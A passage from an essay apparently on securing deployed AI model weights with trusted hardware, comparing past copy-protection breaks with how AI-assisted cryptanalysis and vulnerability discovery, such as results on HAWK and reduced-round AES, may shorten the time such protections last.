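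A protection that would be inadequate for a film studio might therefore be good enough for a model. CSS lasted about two and a half years in public, which could cover most of a model's commercial life. But a model benefits from such a delay only if it arrives on hardware that nobody has broken yet. Attackers can start working on the hardware as soon as they can buy it, even if the customer receives the model much later. A new model on a server that is already vulnerable to TEE.fail may therefore get no such delay.

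A model's danger can also outlast its commercial value, so the short life of AI products is much less reassuring for a dangerous model than for an ordinary one. A model that can help somebody make a biological weapon keeps that ability after its owner releases a better model. A leak of its weights would continue to matter significantly until equally capable models were freely available or society had better defences against what the model can do.

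### Attackers with AI

The times it took to break past copy-protection schemes all date from a period when people had to find the flaws themselves. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published in July 2026, gives a reason to doubt that those times still apply. It concerns HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures designed to resist quantum computers. HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Claude Mythos Preview, working with a researcher who did not specialize in that kind of cryptography, found a much better attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000.

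The attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength. For the smallest version, the expected work fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸. The ratio is

2⁶⁴ ÷ 2³⁸ = 2²⁶ ≈ 67 million

For comparison, Stevenson's attack on CSS reduced the work by a factor of about 33,000. The larger versions of HAWK remain impractical to attack, and nobody had deployed the scheme. How much security those versions lost is less certain. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, Aumasson (2026) estimates that the next size up has at most 108 bits of security instead of the intended 128, and speculates that it could have as few as 81.

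The same model did not break AES, the cipher that can protect the weights. It made an existing attack 200 to 800 times faster, but only on a weakened version with 7 of the usual 10 rounds of scrambling. Even that attack requires the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ (about 4 × 10³¹) blocks of the attacker's choice. A one-terabyte file of weights contains only about 6 × 10¹⁰ of AES's 16-byte blocks, and the deployer did not choose any of them.

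Aumasson thinks the model's failure to find anything stronger may be the more significant result. Years without a published flaw are now weaker evidence that a little-studied scheme is secure, as HAWK shows. AES held up well under the same kind of test, which is a reason to trust it more.

AI may be a greater threat to attestation than to encryption. Attestation depends on digital signatures, which are a form of public-key cryptography. A cryptographer's commentary, *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), explains that such schemes rely on a few mathematical problems with a very convenient structure, and that too few people have studied these problems to rule out further attacks. Ciphers like AES are deliberately messy, which leaves an attacker less structure to exploit.

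Anyone who broke a chip maker's signature scheme could forge attestations from anywhere, without opening a server. This would resemble Stevenson's attack on CSS, which made it pointless to guard individual player keys. The model owner might not be able to repair the damage with an update, because replacing a cryptographic algorithm built into hardware is generally impractical, according to the Confidential Computing Consortium.

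There is no sign of such a break yet. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that rumours in November 2026 that AI had broken RSA, a widely used public-key system, were false. Anthropic had found new ways for a future quantum computer to attack two newer standards, but these attacks pose no immediate threat. Three other papers it released at the same time support the security of the family of systems those standards belong to.

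Software flaws are the more immediate concern. The people who broke CSS and AACS got their first keys from badly protected programs, and AI is already good at finding flaws in programs. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview could find and exploit vulnerabilities in almost every piece of software it tested, including several major cryptographic libraries. The loader, the key service and the internal software of a TEE could all contain such flaws. In 1999 an attacker needed patience and skill to take a program apart instruction by instruction, and AI can now do a growing share of that work.

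Attackers can also check an AI's results more easily than researchers can. The model found the AES result in a week, but two researchers at Anthropic needed nearly a month to become confident in it because nobody can run an attack of that size. A thief who tries a suggested attack on a server will soon know whether it worked by seeing whether the decrypted model runs.

The twelve years that the Xbox One lasted are harder to interpret. AI might have helped Gaasedelen find the weakness sooner, but he also had to build instruments and use them on a real console. A deployer attempting a physical attack would also need people with equipment and practical skill. How long past systems lasted is therefore probably a better guide to physical attacks than to software attacks, for which it is likely to be too optimistic.

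Defenders can use the same AI models, and they can start first. A model owner can search its loader and key service for flaws before sending anything to a customer, and can often fix flaws found later with an update. The reviewers of HAWK learned of its weakness before anyone relied on it, whereas outside experts first saw the CSS cipher when it was already in millions of homes. But a chip maker may be unable to repair hardware flaws in servers already in customers' buildings.
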